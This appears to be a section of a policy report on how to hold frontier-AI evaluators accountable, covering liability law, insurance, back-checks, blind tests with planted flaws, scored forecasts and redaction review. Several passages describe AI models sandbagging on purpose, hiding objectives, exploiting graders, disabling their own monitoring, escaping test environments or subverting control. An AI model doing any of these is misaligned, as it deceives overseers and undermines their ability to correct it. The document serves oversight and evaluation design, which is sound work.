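Required reviews have a mixed record of preventing later failures. After the 2008 crisis, inspectors general reviewed scores of failed banks and often found that examiners had spotted the problems early and done too little about them. Later inspectors general found much the same at Silicon Valley Bank. The reviews establish what supervisors knew and when, which the public would otherwise rarely learn, but agencies decide how much to change.

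### The powers of an examiner and of METR

| | Bank examiner | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Access to records | A right under federal law, backed by subpoenas | An agreement with Anthropic, which can decline requests |
| Lying to the evaluator | A crime | No specific law forbids it |
| Forcing a change | The agency can issue orders, impose fines and remove executives | METR can only recommend |
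| Gifts | Accepting one from a bank under examination is a crime | METR accepts free use of models |
| Jobs | A senior examiner must wait a year before working for the bank | No law imposes a wait |
| Publication | Grades and most findings are confidential | METR publishes, subject to redactions |
| Review after a disaster | Required when the insurance fund loses enough | Nobody is obliged to carry one out |

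METR has an advantage over the bank examiner only in what it can publish. It can tell the public a good deal about Anthropic's weaknesses while there is still time to fix them, whereas an examiner who told a newspaper that a bank was ignoring warnings could face prosecution. In every other row, the examiner has a legal power that METR lacks or faces a legal restriction that METR doesn't.

Governments could use public employees as examiners in AI too. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine American auditing systems, from aircraft to medical software. Public bodies did more of the work themselves where information was sensitive, claims were expensive to verify, and risks to other people were uncertain and potentially severe. All of this is true of frontier AI, so the paper recommends that public bodies help conduct the most safety-critical tests of models,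 while private auditors do more of the routine work under public oversight. It estimates that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff. The study describes who does the auditing but does not measure how well it works, and Silicon Valley Bank shows that supervision can fail even when the supervisors are public employees with full access.

The difference in legal powers also determines who can check the evaluator's work afterwards. The Federal Reserve's inspector general could read the examiners' files on Silicon Valley Bank. When Byrne's committee asked to see METR's full report, Anthropic refused. White assured the committee that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, but the committee could not check that assurance against the full report.

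## Should an evaluator be liable when it is wrong?

If someone sued over harm from one of Anthropic's models, a court could order the company to hand over the full METR report it refused to give Byrne's committee. A court can also order an evaluator to compensate people harmed by its mistake, which a parliamentary committee or an inspector general cannot do.

Supporters of liability say it compensates victims and gives evaluators a reason to take care. If another week of testing costs $50,000 and lowers the chance of a $100 million accident from 1 percent to 0.8 percent, it saves the people at risk $200,000 on average. But an evaluator that never pays for accidents saves $50,000 by skipping that week.

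Opponents reply that a single claim could ruin an evaluator. If an evaluator charges $1 million for an assessment and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of owing $1 billion, its expected liability equals its fee. It might leave the field, or protect itself by calling every model dangerous. People hurt by a dangerous model are more likely to sue than people denied a safe one, so liability mostly discourages false reassurance and may encourage false alarms.

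### Lenders and investors who relied on a report

In 1924 the accounting firm Touche, Niven certified the accounts of a rubber importer that was insolvent. The firm supplied 32 signed copies, knowing that the importer would show them to lenders but not knowing which ones. A lender called Ultramares relied on the accounts to lend the importer money, and lost it. In *Ultramares Corporation v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court ruled that Ultramares could not sue the auditors for ordinary carelessness. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Ultramares could still sue for fraud, and a jury could infer fraud from an audit so careless that the auditors had no real belief in the accounts.

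Many American states have since become somewhat more willing to let lenders sue an auditor that knew they would rely on its report. By this reasoning, a company that bought access to a model after reading METR's public report would probably have no negligence claim against METR, but an insurer that had commissioned a private report from an evaluator might have a claim against that evaluator.

Rating agencies in the United States also argued that their ratings were opinions protected by the First Amendment. Courts that accepted this defense required proof that the agency knew its rating was false or recklessly ignored the truth. Orange County, California, sued S&P for about $2 billion after going bankrupt in 1994, and settled for $140,000. But in 2009, a federal judge in New York rejected the defense for ratings that the agencies had given only to a select group of investors. An AI evaluator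 that publishes its findings may therefore have more protection than one that sells them privately.

Australian courts, by contrast, held S&P liable for giving its AAA rating to a complicated debt product created by the bank ABN Amro. Thirteen local councils in New South Wales lost most of the roughly A$16 million they had invested in it. The trial judge found that no reasonably competent agency could have given that rating, partly because S&P had used figures from the bank without checking them. In 2014, in the case known as *Bathurst*, the Full Federal Court upheld S&P's liability even though the councils had no contract with it. Cardozo's fear applied less there because S&P knew that buyers of the notes might lose money, and they could not lose more than they had invested. There is no such limit on the losses if a model that an AI evaluator has cleared helps someone attack a power grid.

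American authorities did better than private investors. S&P paid $1.375 billion in 2015 to settle claims by the Justice Department, 19 states and the District of Columbia over its mortgage ratings, and Moody's paid nearly $864 million in 2017. The Justice Department accused S&P of lying about being objective, and S&P argued that nobody should take such statements literally. An AI evaluator that falsely claimed to be independent could face a similar case even if nobody proved its test scores wrong.

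### What happened when Congress made agencies easier to sue

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 exposed rating agencies to the stricter liability that experts face when companies quote them in offering documents. The agencies responded by refusing to let issuers quote their ratings. Rules at the time required ratings in the documents for many public sales of asset-backed securities, so those sales stalled. Within days the SEC gave way and told issuers they could leave the ratings out, and that November it extended this permission indefinitely.

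*Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) compared corporate bond ratings before and after the act, allowing for changes in the companies' finances and the economy. Ratings became lower and less informative after the act, which suggests that the drop was not a healthy correction. Agencies more often gave speculative grades to companies that did not go on to default, and bond prices reacted less to downgrades. The effects were strongest where Fitch had a small market share, because Moody's and S&P had the most reputation to protect there.

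This is the best evidence that liability leads to defensive findings, but it has a serious weakness because the act affected every agency at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. The act also brought new inspections and rules, and followed a crisis that had already damaged the agencies' reputation. Ed deHaan (2017) found that corporate ratings performed better after the crisis while investors relied on them less. If he is right, the weaker reaction to downgrades may reflect lost trust instead of worse ratings. The original study also covers corporate bonds, not the mortgage securities whose ratings had been most wrong.

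### Patients who never saw the certificate

Someone hurt by an AI model will often never have heard of its evaluator. Courts tend to be more generous to claims for physical injury than to claims for lost money. In 1969 a California appeals court let a woman sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* after she slipped in shoes that carried the magazine's seal of approval, although the publisher had neither made nor sold them.

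The breast-implant case tested this on a far larger scale. The manufacturer, Poly Implant Prothèse, collapsed in 2010, leaving its German certifier, TÜV Rheinland, as one of the few parties that could pay. TÜV said the company had deceived it too. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, argued that TÜV should have made surprise inspections and checked purchase records, which would have revealed the industrial silicone.

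In *Schmitt* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that medical device certifiers had no general duty under EU law to inspect without notice, test devices or read business records. But a certifier with evidence that a device might not meet the requirements had to take all necessary steps to find out. The court left it to national law to decide whether patients could claim damages. Germany's highest civil court then rejected Schmitt's claim because she had not shown that the certifier, TÜV, had any such evidence.

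French courts disagreed for years over whether TÜV was liable. A commercial court in Toulon held it liable in 2013, an appeals court reversed that decision in 2015, and France's highest civil court overturned the reversal in 2018. In May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV negligent in a case involving about 2,700 women, for some of whom the case had taken ten years. EU legislators acted sooner, passing a regulation in 2017 that requires certifiers to make unannounced visits at least once every five years.

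The rule in *Schmitt* would suit AI evaluators fairly well. METR cannot search all of Anthropic's records, but it would have to follow up if a transcript suggested that a model had attacked a real company. But under this rule, an evaluator could reduce its legal risk by not looking very hard.

### Government evaluators

The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the US government for its employees' negligence, except over "discretionary functions". *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988) clarified this exception. Kevan Berkovitz, a baby, caught polio from an oral vaccine and was left almost completely paralyzed. His family alleged that officials had licensed the vaccine without receiving test data that regulations required, and had released a batch that failed the government's own standards.

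The Supreme Court unanimously let the case go ahead. It held that the exception covers only employees' choices that involve public policy, so it does not apply when an official breaks a specific, mandatory rule.

If the American AI center chose to spend a month on biological weapons and a day on hacking, a victim of hacking could hardly sue. If a binding rule required staff to disconnect test machines from the internet and they forgot, anyone harmed as a result might have a case. Agencies therefore have a reason to write guidance instead of binding rules, although those are easier for outsiders to enforce. A separate exception bars claims based on false statements by the government, even careless ones. In 1961, a couple who had overpaid for a house because of a faulty federal appraisal lost their claim under this exception. A company that lost money by relying on a wrong test report from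 the center would probably lose its claim for the same reason.

### What the American bills would do

The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026) would make a licensed IVO immune from every claim for loss caused by the "materialization of a catastrophic risk" in a model it had audited. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct. The victim would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases, and could not obtain the IVO's documents until the court had dealt with any motion to dismiss. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* describes IVOs as immune without mentioning the exception.

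The drafters took the definition of willful misconduct from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medicines. One clause of the draft still requires victims to describe misconduct relating to a "covered countermeasure administered to" them.

The draft's successor, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), omits that clause but keeps the immunity. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in a House committee. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Under this wording, an IVO could be liable for an accident that hurt ten people but immune for one that hurt a thousand. The exception to immunity covers only death and serious injury, so a company that lost $2 billion could not sue an IVO that had lied.

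The bill relies on licensing instead. The Commerce Department would have to revoke an IVO's license if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the IVO model, welcomed the bill as a step toward verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". Losing a license could put an IVO out of business, but revocation would not compensate victims, and it would require officials to admit that they had licensed an incompetent evaluator. The bill also forbids IVOs to lie in their reports, but its fines for breaking the verification rules apply only to developers.

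Connecticut's pilot gives developers some help in court but gives the evaluators, called IVOs, no immunity. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), a developer sued over injury or property damage can show the court that an IVO verified its model, if the verification covered that harm. The developer loses this benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a correction the IVO required. It also cannot use the verification against the state's attorney general. Even with the verification, a jury could find the developer negligent.

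Fathom says this benefit gives companies a meaningful incentive to volunteer. The benefit may be modest, since courts often let defendants present evidence of outside checks anyway. Under the act, each IVO proposes its own definition of acceptable risk for the state to approve, so the state plays a smaller part in setting the standards than Kalkar and colleagues suggest.

California's position is less clear. AI Frontiers reported that SB 813, which would have let certified developers earn protection from liability, failed this session, whereas Kalkar and colleagues list it as enacted. Both could be partly right if lawmakers dropped that protection and passed the rest of the bill.

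### An injury with nobody to sue

Suppose an IVO carelessly skips a test and clears a model, and an attacker then uses the model to shut down several hospitals, killing sixty patients. The families cannot find the attacker, so they sue the developer. The developer shows the jury the IVO's certificate and persuades them that it was reasonable to rely on a licensed expert. Normally the families could also sue the IVO, but not if the law makes it immune. A claim against the agency that licensed the IVO would probably fail under the discretionary-function exception.

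Neither the federal bill nor Connecticut's act creates this gap alone. The June draft expressly preserved victims' rights under state common law, the rules judges develop through their decisions. The FRONTIER Act has no such clause. It preserves generally applicable state laws, which probably include ordinary negligence law, but bars states from imposing some new "requirements" on developers. Developers' lawyers would surely cite *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), in which the Supreme Court held that "requirements" in a law on medical devices included common-law duties. A patient injured when a catheter burst therefore could not sue its manufacturer over a design the FDA had approved.

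When Congress limited lawsuits against makers of childhood vaccines in 1986, it also set up a program to compensate people injured by the vaccines, funded by a tax on each dose. The program has paid out more than $5 billion. The emergency-medicine law that the AI bills borrow from also has a compensation fund, but the FRONTIER Act does not.

### Letting insurers choose the evaluators

The essay in AI Frontiers, republished by the Institute for Law & AI, proposes requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated the danger would have to pay the claims, so it would have a reason to hire good evaluators and charge risky developers more. Insurers have done this with boilers since the 1860s, when a company in Hartford, Connecticut, began inspecting the boilers it covered.

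Boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn which ones were dangerous. AI catastrophes are rare, and there are few developers. Even if five developers each went four years without a catastrophe, that record would be consistent with an annual risk of up to 14 percent per developer. An insurer would therefore have to base its prices largely on the judgment of evaluators, whose reliability is already in question.

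Caps on cover also weaken the insurer's incentive to pay for evaluations. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, and the policy pays at most $1 billion. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $1 million. An evaluation that led to changes halving the risk would save the public $50 million a year but the insurer only $500,000, so the insurer would not pay $2 million for that evaluation. Nuclear power has a version of this problem. American reactor operators buy about $500 million of private cover per site and share a pool of about $16 billion, and the law caps their liability at the combined amount.

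Having money at stake does not ensure good judgment either. The insurance group AIG guaranteed billions of dollars of mortgage-linked securities before 2008, misjudged their risk about as badly as the rating agencies had, and needed a government rescue of up to $182 billion. Insurance also covers only harm the developer is legally liable for, so a liability shield for certified developers would remove much of the insurer's reason to check them. The proposal seems most useful for moderate, fairly frequent harms such as data theft, where insurers can learn from claims.

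### Honest tests and careless conclusions

Evaluators need protection from developers as well as from victims. A developer may ban or sue a researcher who breaks its terms of service while looking for dangerous behavior. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked companies to promise not to ban or sue researchers acting in good faith. Charnock and colleagues also want embedded evaluators and developers to agree on legal protections before work begins.

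Protecting evaluators from lawsuits over critical reports makes it safer for them to look for problems and report what they find. Immunity for careless favorable findings weakens their incentive to look. The FRONTIER Act offers this immunity but little protection for critical reports. It covers losses from a catastrophe that has happened, so it would help an IVO that wrongly cleared a model. It would apparently not apply if a developer sued over sales lost because of a critical report, since no catastrophe would have occurred.

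Lawmakers could protect honest criticism without excusing gross carelessness, and they could limit damages so that one mistake does not bankrupt an evaluator. Germany caps what auditors of listed companies owe for ordinary negligence at €16 million per audit, but since the collapse of the payments company Wirecard the cap has not applied to gross negligence. A similar rule for AI evaluators would leave victims of a catastrophe with far less than full compensation, so they would still need a solvent developer or a public fund. Protection for testing should not cover harm to bystanders, because they never agreed to the test. If an evaluator leaves a test machine connected to the internet and a model breaks into a company's systems, the protection should not apply, even if the evaluator acted in good faith.

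## Which checks would suit evaluators of frontier AI?

A court can compensate victims only after the harm, and a catastrophe could cost more than any evaluator or developer can pay. Other checks could catch an evaluator's mistakes sooner or make them less likely. Hardly anyone has tried these checks on AI evaluators, so most of the evidence comes from other fields.

### A common fund

Lawmakers could make developers pay into a common fund that hires evaluators and assigns them to companies. This mainly addresses capture, since an evaluator would no longer need to please a company to get its next job. In the version Kalkar and colleagues describe, evaluators would bid for each job with a plan of what they would test and how. A committee whose members serve fixed terms would reject bids that were technically weak or insecure, and compare prices only among the rest. A company could object that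 its assigned evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked a necessary skill, but could not pick a replacement.

The fund would pay evaluators as they reached agreed milestones, such as handing over evidence in a form that others can inspect. The administrator who pays them would not see the findings. Kalkar and colleagues would also forbid extra pay for finding more failures, because such pay could encourage false alarms.

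The best evidence for this arrangement is the Gujarat trial, though the trial combined it with back-checks and pay for accuracy. S&P's ratings rose after it began charging issuers, which also suggests that the source of payment matters.

Companies could start a voluntary fund without waiting for a law. Kalkar and colleagues point to Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's decisions about users' posts. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to run the board for six years, and the trust holds the members' contracts. But Meta decides whether to add more money, so the board depends on Meta in the long run. An AI fund with several contributors would depend less on any one of them.

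A compulsory fund would also create a risk, because one committee would control much of every evaluator's income. Kalkar and colleagues therefore propose that a publicly accountable body approve the fund's budget and fees, and that the accounts be audited every year.

### Repeating part of an evaluation

To back-check an AI evaluation, a second team would wait until the first evaluator had filed its results, then pick some of the exercises at random. It would rerun them on the same version of the model, which the developer would have to keep available, and grade the transcripts again. Nobody should know in advance which exercises will be picked, or the evaluator could polish those, as KPMG's staff polished their files.

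Back-checks are good at finding common faults but often miss rare ones. If an evaluator ran hundreds of exercises and made errors in 10 percent of them, checkers who repeated 10 at random would have a 65 percent chance of including a faulty one (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and checkers who repeated 20 would have an 88 percent chance. But if 7 transcripts in 140,000 contain an attack on a real company, a random 1 percent of the transcripts has only a 7 percent chance of including any of the 7. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore also check evaluations that have high stakes or draw credible complaints. The checkers would accept the work, require corrections or declare it materially deficient. An evaluator that had reached unsupported conclusions would have to redo the analysis at its own expense.

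Repeating a fifth of the exercises should add less than a fifth to the cost, because the second team doesn't have to design anything. University laboratories could do the work, as engineering colleges did in Gujarat, or another evaluator could. Anthropic says it is in early discussions with several more organizations, including Hugging Face. But back-checks cannot make up for a badly chosen set of tests, such as Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.

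### Planted flaws

Measuring how often evaluators miss a dangerous model requires test cases with known answers. In a proficiency test, a separate team gives some models a known flaw, mixes them with sound ones, and counts how many flaws the evaluators find and how many sound models they wrongly flag.

Researchers have already tested auditors on models with deliberately planted hidden behavior. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic secretly trained a model to exploit errors in the system that graded its answers. Four teams looked for the hidden objective. The three with access to the model's weights and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues ran a harder test at the British AI Security Institute. One team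 altered five models so that some of them deliberately performed below their ability, and the other team could not reliably tell which ones.

These teams knew they were taking a test, so they probably tried harder than usual. Forensic laboratories can avoid this problem with blind tests. Hundl and colleagues (2020) report in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* that quality staff in Houston added 973 invented samples to the real caseload from 2015 to 2018, and that analysts recognized only 51 as tests. Kalkar and colleagues want blind tests for AI evaluators too.

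Anthropic would struggle to disguise a whole model from METR, whose staff know which models the company has. A company could more easily hide 20 invented transcripts of an agent disabling its own monitoring among the millions an evaluator searches. Anthropic might have learned from such a test in July that its AI agent was overlooking transcripts. Planting flaws costs little compared with training a frontier model, but planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, so a good result only shows that the evaluator can find flaws like those planted.

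### Predictions that someone else scores

Evaluators could also publish dated predictions with probabilities attached, and an outside group could record what happened. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

score = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose one evaluator gives a 10 percent chance that another team will get the invented model to capture at least 10 flags within three months, and a second evaluator gives a 60 percent chance. If it happens, the first scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and the second scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If it doesn't, they score 0.01 and 0.36.

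The formula rewards honesty. If an evaluator believes the chance is *q* but publishes *p*, the score it should expect is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. An evaluator that shades its estimates to please a company therefore expects a worse score.

A score on a single prediction means little, because events with a 10 percent chance sometimes happen. If each event in a series has a 60 percent chance, an evaluator that always says 60 percent will average a Brier score of 0.24, and one that always says 40 percent will average a worse score of 0.28. That gap would reach twice its standard error only after about 100 independent predictions.

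AI catastrophes will be too rare to test an evaluator's forecasts, and an evaluator that underestimates the risk can score better in years without one. If the true risk from a model is 1 percent a year, an evaluator that correctly says 1 percent scores 0.0001 in each year without a catastrophe, while one that says 0.1 percent gets a better score of 0.000001. There is an 82 percent chance of going 20 years in a row without a catastrophe. Evaluators therefore need to predict intermediate events that happen often enough to score, such as whether outside researchers will get around a model's safeguards by March, whether an agent will escape its test environment this year, or what a back-check will find.

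In a large forecasting tournament on world politics, Mellers and colleagues (2014) found that people randomly assigned to receive brief training in probability, or to work in teams, predicted more accurately. But experts can still forecast AI progress badly. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI specialists and forecasters with excellent records how likely an AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Their typical answers were 8.6 percent and 2.3 percent, respectively. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025, which gives those forecasts Brier scores of 0.84 and 0.95.

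Accuracy about such events does not guarantee accuracy about catastrophes, which may depend on things no short-term question covers. Evaluators could make their records look better by choosing easy questions, so someone else should write some of the questions and give those to every evaluator. Evaluators should make each prediction conditional on the release of the version they assessed, so that it lapses if a warning leads the developer to repair the model. Forecasting would mainly require staff time. Lawyers may object to publishing low probabilities, since a victim could later quote them in court.

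### Reading what the company removed

When a company and an evaluator disagree about a redaction, the company currently decides. A panel of perhaps three security-cleared reviewers could instead read the full report, rule on each disputed passage within two weeks, and state publicly whether the redacted evidence supports the conclusions. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators state whether redactions are material, which is useful, but an evaluator is poorly placed to notice that it has misread its own evidence.

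The panel would need a standard to apply. The AI Evaluator Forum would allow only redactions that protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety, and would put a time limit on the process. A company could claim that almost anything is intellectual property, so the panel would spend most of its time deciding which interests are critical. Because training methods go out of date quickly, redactions could also lapse after a year unless the company justified them again.

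Air pollution research offers a precedent. In 1993, researchers at Harvard reported that death rates were 26 percent higher in the dirtiest of six American cities than in the cleanest. The US government relied on the study when it set limits on fine particles, and industry demanded the underlying data, which included confidential health records. Harvard never released the records publicly, but it gave them to a team chosen by the Health Effects Institute, which, as Kalkar and colleagues note, receives money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. In 2000 the team reported a difference of 28 percent.

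That reanalysis took about three years, which is far too long for an AI model. Rulings on secrecy can be quicker. Since the 1990s, an American government panel has heard appeals from people whose requests to declassify documents were refused, and it has released at least some more text in most of the documents it has ruled on. This suggests that organizations left to judge their own secrets withhold too much. For METR's November assessment, Anthropic could appoint such a panel now by agreement. Only a law could make the rulings binding on a company that did not agree to them.

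### Staff who leave

An evaluator's staff should report talks with a company about a job as soon as they begin, and stop working on that company the same day. If someone leaves for a company, another team should reexamine that person's last year of work on it. This review would be independent, unlike a rating agency's look-back review of its own work, and a back-checking team could do it by repeating a few extra evaluations.

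The studies of rating analysts provide good evidence that people favor future employers, but little evidence on whether recusal or look-backs help. Brundage and colleagues also recommend cooling-off periods, in which people who move between an AI company and an auditor must wait before taking certain roles. These would be more burdensome, because the field is small and AI companies pay well. They may also need legislation, because California, where METR is based, generally refuses to enforce contracts that stop people from taking a new job.

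### Dissents and appeals

Evaluators who disagree with their team's conclusion could write a page explaining why and publish it with the report. In laboratory experiments by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006), groups whose members initially disagreed shared more information and made better decisions than groups that agreed, even when nobody started with the right answer. Publication gives managers a reason to take a dissenter seriously before the report is final, and helps readers see how much a conclusion depended on one disputed choice.

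An appeals process would let the company challenge a published finding, along with anyone else who named a specific error and showed how it might change the conclusion. Different staff would then reexamine the point and publish an answer. In Kalkar and colleagues' scheme, a separate panel of evaluators would handle such disputes, but only the company could raise them. Others need to be able to appeal too, because a company has no reason to challenge a finding that is wrongly reassuring.

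A company could use appeals to delay a damaging report, so the original finding should stand until the reviewers decide. Outsiders could flood a small evaluator with complaints, so someone would have to screen them and quickly reject the weak ones. There is little evidence that appeals make regulators more accurate, so the case for them is that they are fair and cost fairly little.

### Reviews after a failure

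If a model causes a serious accident after an evaluator has cleared it, another body should find out what the evaluator missed. The law should define the trigger for this review in advance, as American banking law does. One trigger might be any death or major break-in involving a cleared model. Another might be harm to outsiders from the evaluator's own tests, which would have covered the British institute and Irregular in 2026.

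When the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates a plane crash, it can also examine how the government's aviation regulator supervised the manufacturer or airline. The board has been fully independent of the Department of Transportation since 1975. It cannot order changes, but the department must answer its recommendations within 90 days. Victims cannot use its reports as evidence in a lawsuit, though they can still use the underlying facts. This restriction makes witnesses more willing to talk.

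Such inquiries can achieve little when agencies ignore the lessons, as reviews of failed banks show. A permanent board would also be expensive to keep ready for rare events. Kalkar and colleagues propose a fund reserved for investigating incidents. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto its use.

### A threshold chosen before the test

Somebody other than the evaluator should decide, before testing starts, what result makes a model too dangerous. For the invented model, a public agency might require evaluators to be 95 percent confident that a determined attacker could not get the model to capture 10 flags. The evaluator would still choose how to test, and could tell the agency that the threshold made no sense. Most of the discretion over acceptable risk would move to people voters can remove.

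Medical trials provide some evidence for committing in advance. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked at large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Among those published before 2000, 17 of 30 found a significant benefit. Once researchers had to register their main measure of success before starting, only 2 of the next 25 trials found a significant benefit. Other changes may have contributed, but the drop suggests that many earlier successes came from choosing the measure after seeing the data.

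Choosing who sets the threshold is a political decision. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill that Anthropic has floated in Congress, under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk" of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A company that helps write the threshold can make it hard to reach, and can do so without interfering with any evaluator's work. Legislators are also slow, so they would probably do better to set the acceptable level of harm and let an agency decide which test results correspond to it.

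### Government institutes and company red teams

A government institute faces pressure from ministers that an outside evaluator does not. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the official economic forecasts, offers a model. By law, ministers cannot tell it what to forecast, and they need a parliamentary committee's consent to appoint or dismiss its chair. Every year it publishes a report comparing its forecasts with what happened. Its chair is still accountable for the office's mistakes, and resigned in December 2025 after it accidentally released a budget forecast early.

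Parliament could give the AI Security Institute the same protection. Ministers could still set its broad priorities, but they would have to do so in writing and send a copy to the House of Commons committee that oversees the institute. An annual report could list the models the institute asked for but was refused permission to test, its corrections, its back-check results and its prediction scores. A technical auditor with security clearance could examine a few evaluations each year. In the United States, Congress would need to provide similar protection by law, because a president can revoke an executive order.

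The main problem for a company's red team is that managers can suppress its findings. The head of the team should send every release assessment unedited to a board committee and meet the committee without executives present, and the company should need the committee's consent to dismiss them. Team members who disagree with an assessment should be able to attach their reasons. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, investigators found that engineers had asked for images of the damaged wing and that managers had not obtained them. The investigators recommended a technical authority outside the shuttle program's chain of command and budget. A board could set up the equivalent at almost no cost, though directors who want to release a model could still ignore the warnings.

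### Four existing designs

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the first level, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. Brundage and colleagues consider this level the best of current practice and recommend it as a minimum for all frontier AI. They want the most advanced developers to reach the second level soon, which requires more access, less trust in the company's statements and a broader look at the organization. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

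The levels would stop a company from presenting a week of remote testing as a full audit. But they mainly measure how far the auditor has to trust the company. Readers also need to know whether the auditor is competent, because a careless team with excellent access could reach a high level and still misread the evidence. Brundage and colleagues separately propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modeled on the American audit board. It could revoke accreditation, and its standards would need government approval.

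Kalkar and colleagues divide the work among more bodies. Lawmakers would decide which risks need evaluation, a standards body would write the rules, an oversight body would license evaluators and inspect their work, and the fund would hire them. The oversight body would not test models itself, unlike the American center under the June draft bill. Of the four designs, this one does the most to hold evaluators to account, but Kalkar and colleagues admit that most of the institutions don't exist. The system would take years to build, and a smaller country might not find enough people to staff it.

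Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or refute developers' specific safety claims. Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that developers should be able to make about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the mechanisms that align and control it. The claims are that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests suggest the model has no tendency toward it, that the model never attempted it during internal use, and that anyone monitoring the model's reasoning would notice it. Apollo is assessing versions of these claims at OpenAI and, according to Mowshowitz, will publish two reports that include the questions it could not answer.

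Specific claims make an evaluator's work easier to check, because a second team knows exactly what the first one was trying to refute. The third claim is the hardest to establish. One transcript could refute it, but a search that finds nothing only puts an upper limit on how common such attempts are. Apollo could attach a probability to each claim, which others could then score. Apollo's design covers one family of risks and includes no body to examine Apollo's own work.

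The public testers that Stein and colleagues recommend would suit evidence too sensitive for private firms, such as classified cyber tests. The fund could assign private evaluators to the other work. Public testers would need the same back-checks and tests with planted flaws as private ones.

### Who checks the checkers?

The people who check evaluators may need checkers of their own, but in practice each extra layer catches fewer mistakes. Suppose evaluators miss 20 of every 100 dangerous models, and each further layer independently catches 80 percent of those still missed. The first layer of checkers catches 16 of the 20, and the second catches about 3 of the remaining 4. At some point the money would do more good spent on better tests.

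Real checkers share training, friends and assumptions, so the second layer would probably catch fewer than 16. Evaluators could also go easy on one another. Deloitte's favorable review of Arthur Andersen is a warning against relying only on peers. Planted flaws reduce this reliance because the correct answer is known in advance, and the same method can test the people who run back-checks. Scored predictions also reduce it, because events show whether they were right.

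Politicians can also weaken a body that supervises evaluators. Congress and the SEC have shown how easily they can shrink an audit board. An AI equivalent would be safer if a fixed levy funded it and it had to publish its back-check results, so that reporters and legislators would notice if the checks stopped.

### Too few experts, delay and leaks

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group of frontier developers, observed that few outside organizations could assess frontier models rigorously and securely. Extra checks would draw on the same people. But back-checks require more common skills than designing a new test does, and a statistician or a security tester could do many of them. The NTSB deals with its own shortage of experts by letting manufacturers' engineers supply facts to an investigation while its staff write the conclusions. Similarly, AI companies' engineers could help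 reviewers understand training data while the reviewers write the conclusions.

Evaluators could also hand some of the work to AI agents. Agents can rerun exercises cheaply, but METR found that they were often unreliable in its investigation at OpenAI, so people would have to check samples of their work.

Delay is a serious drawback, since Kalkar and colleagues cite an estimate that leading companies now release a new model about every two months. If every back-check took a month and had to be done before release, the checks would take up half of each cycle. When a model stays on the developer's servers, most back-checks can wait until after release, because the developer can restrict or withdraw the model if a check finds a problem. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back, so back-checks for dangerous capabilities should come before publication. Brundage and colleagues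 propose that findings expire when their key assumptions no longer hold, which would keep customers from relying on a report about an older version.

More reviewers also means more people who could leak secrets. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators, supervising them, limiting what they can take away and keeping them out of unrelated parts of the company. Apollo Research already shares sensitive information with as few people as practical. A panel of three would add a modest risk at a company where hundreds of employees know the same secrets. The company could still fairly object to reviewers who might later work for a competitor, and a cooling-off period would protect both the company and the public.

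### Accountability can make people conform

Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed decades of psychology experiments in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and found that accountability does not reliably make people think better. People tend to move toward their audience's views when they know them, and to defend their decisions when they have to explain them afterward. Accountability encouraged careful, self-critical thinking mainly when people knew in advance that they would face a well-informed audience whose views they did not know, and which cared about accuracy, was more interested in their reasoning than in the outcome, and was entitled to an explanation.

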